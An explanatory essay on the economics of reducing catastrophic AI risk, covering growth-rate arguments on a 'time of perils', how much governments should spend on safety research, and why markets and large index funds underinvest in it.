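People who worry about dangerous technology often want to slow its development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that this can increase the risk in the long run. Write δ(A) for the annual hazard at technology level A. If technology always advances, the total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

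X = ∫ δ(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA.

The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the total hazard over all time. Suppose the world must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.2% a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the risk is about 9.5%. If technology advances twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk falls to about 4.9%. If progress stops during the stage, the hazard continues forever and catastrophe is eventually certain.

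This would be little comfort if every later stage were just as dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the danger to fall because safety is a luxury. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives while the lives themselves become more valuable, so they will give up a larger share of income for protection. The danger can then rise at first and fall later, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In an earlier version of the paper, Aschenbrenner (2020) called the period of heightened danger a "time of perils" and warned that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the economy and the returns to safety research soon diminish.

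The argument assumes that all technologies speed up together, but AI companies could make their systems more capable much faster than anyone learns to control them. It also applies less well to transition risks. If each dangerous invention carries a fixed risk however quickly it arrives, speeding up doesn't change the total risk, while stopping avoids it altogether. The newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), claims more cautiously that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

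A planner with a hundred-year horizon might still prefer slower progress. If the dangerous stage in the example began in 120 years, it would pose no risk within the century. Doubling the speed would cut the total risk by about half, to 4.9%, but the stage would begin in 60 years and all of that risk would fall within the century. Growth is also not a substitute for safety spending, since in this model the hazard falls only because richer people pay to reduce it.

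### Objections to the spending

Nobody knows how well the spending would work. Jones's simulations assume that spending a year's GDP would remove between 0% and 99% of the avoidable risk, with every value in that range equally likely. This shows how the best amount to spend varies, but the range is an assumption. If the full cost is counted and the risk over the decade is 5%, the best amount is zero when spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 28% of the avoidable risk. The reply is that a government doesn't need to know the value of spending a year's GDP before it spends a small fraction of 1%. The first projects are likely to be the most effective, and their results would help to show whether to continue.

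The second objection is that the probability is disputed. In *Existential risk from transformative AI* (2024), Growiec calls for more public money for safety research and considers whether such spending would be a case of "Pascal's mugging". The published estimates are far too high for that comparison to hold, but the dispute still matters for large programmes. If the risk over a century is 0.4%, the lowest estimate in the planning range, and is spread evenly, only about 0.04% falls in the next ten years. Spending 1% of GDP throughout that decade would then cost more than it was worth to people now alive, even if it removed the risk completely. The $100 billion programme would break even if it removed about a fourteenth of the risk. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he cannot say exactly what the right number is.

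Safety spending could also increase the danger by making AI more capable or more attractive to use. Suppose a research programme lowers the chance that a very powerful system goes wrong from 10% to 9%, but also makes such systems easier to sell, raising the chance that someone builds one this century from 50% to 60%. The overall risk rises from 5% to 5.4%. This cannot happen in Jones's model, where more spending always lowers the risk.

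The best reply is to choose projects that do little to speed up AI. Leigh's examples in the Australian Treasury lecture include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, and testing AI models before release. This reply works less well for research on controlling AI systems, because the same discovery can make a system both safer and more useful. Governments could also improve safety by accepting slower AI development, which would mean losing economic output instead of funding research. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

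### Why private investors spend too little

Suppose a $1 billion programme would lower everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. At $10 million a life, the programme would be worth $100 to each American, or about $34 billion in total. No individual would pay $1 billion for a benefit of $100. A company couldn't charge for the benefit either, because people who refused to pay would be just as safe. Economists call this kind of benefit a public good, and markets usually provide too little of it.

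Governments can solve this problem within a country by raising taxes, but Leigh points out that they face the same problem with each other. A country of 5 million people that valued lives at $10 million would gain $500 million from the programme, half its cost, so it would do better not to pay and to hope that the United States did. The people with most at stake may be those not yet born, who cannot vote, buy insurance or compensate anyone for protecting them. How much this adds to the shortfall depends on whether it counts as a loss if they never exist, which philosophers dispute.

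Leigh also argues that the market rewards the wrong kind of invention, because a company can sell a more capable model, while much of the benefit of a new safeguard goes to its rivals and the public. Politicians also have too little incentive to reduce risk, because they struggle to show voters that they prevented a catastrophe. Despite repeated warnings from SARS, Ebola and other outbreaks, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity for Covid-19 in early 2020.

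### Whether owners of the whole market have a stronger motive

Large pension funds, index funds and sovereign wealth funds own small stakes in thousands of companies. Suppose an AI company could earn an extra £10 billion by releasing a system early, but the release would cost other companies an expected £50 billion through accidents and cyberattacks. An investor who owned shares only in the AI company would want the early release. A fund that owned 1% of every company would gain £100 million on that holding but expect to lose £500 million on the rest, so it would want the company to wait.

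Such owners therefore have a stronger financial motive than ordinary shareholders to prevent survivable disasters. They also have some financial motive to prevent extinction. If extinction is less likely, someone is more likely to be alive to receive future profits, so share prices should rise today if other investors notice the lower risk. But a risk of this size is very hard to detect in market prices, so a fund could easily pay for safety and never see the gain in its accounts.

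Owning shares across the whole market reduces the public-good problem without removing it. If a £1 billion safety programme raised the value of all shares by £50 billion, a fund with 1% of the market would gain £500 million, so it would lose money by paying for the programme alone. Ten such funds that shared the cost would each pay £100 million for the same £500 million gain, but each would still have an incentive to let the other nine pay.

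These funds also own the AI companies, and they profit when AI replaces workers or grows faster than expected. If the early release added £60 billion to the AI company's value instead of £10 billion, the fund would gain overall, even though people outside the stock market might bear large losses. The fund's influence may also be limited, because founders often keep control of the votes and public shareholders have no say in private companies. The funds' members would die in an extinction, which gives them a much stronger reason to want it prevented than their portfolios do. But everyone else shares that reason, and governments are better placed than fund managers to act on it.
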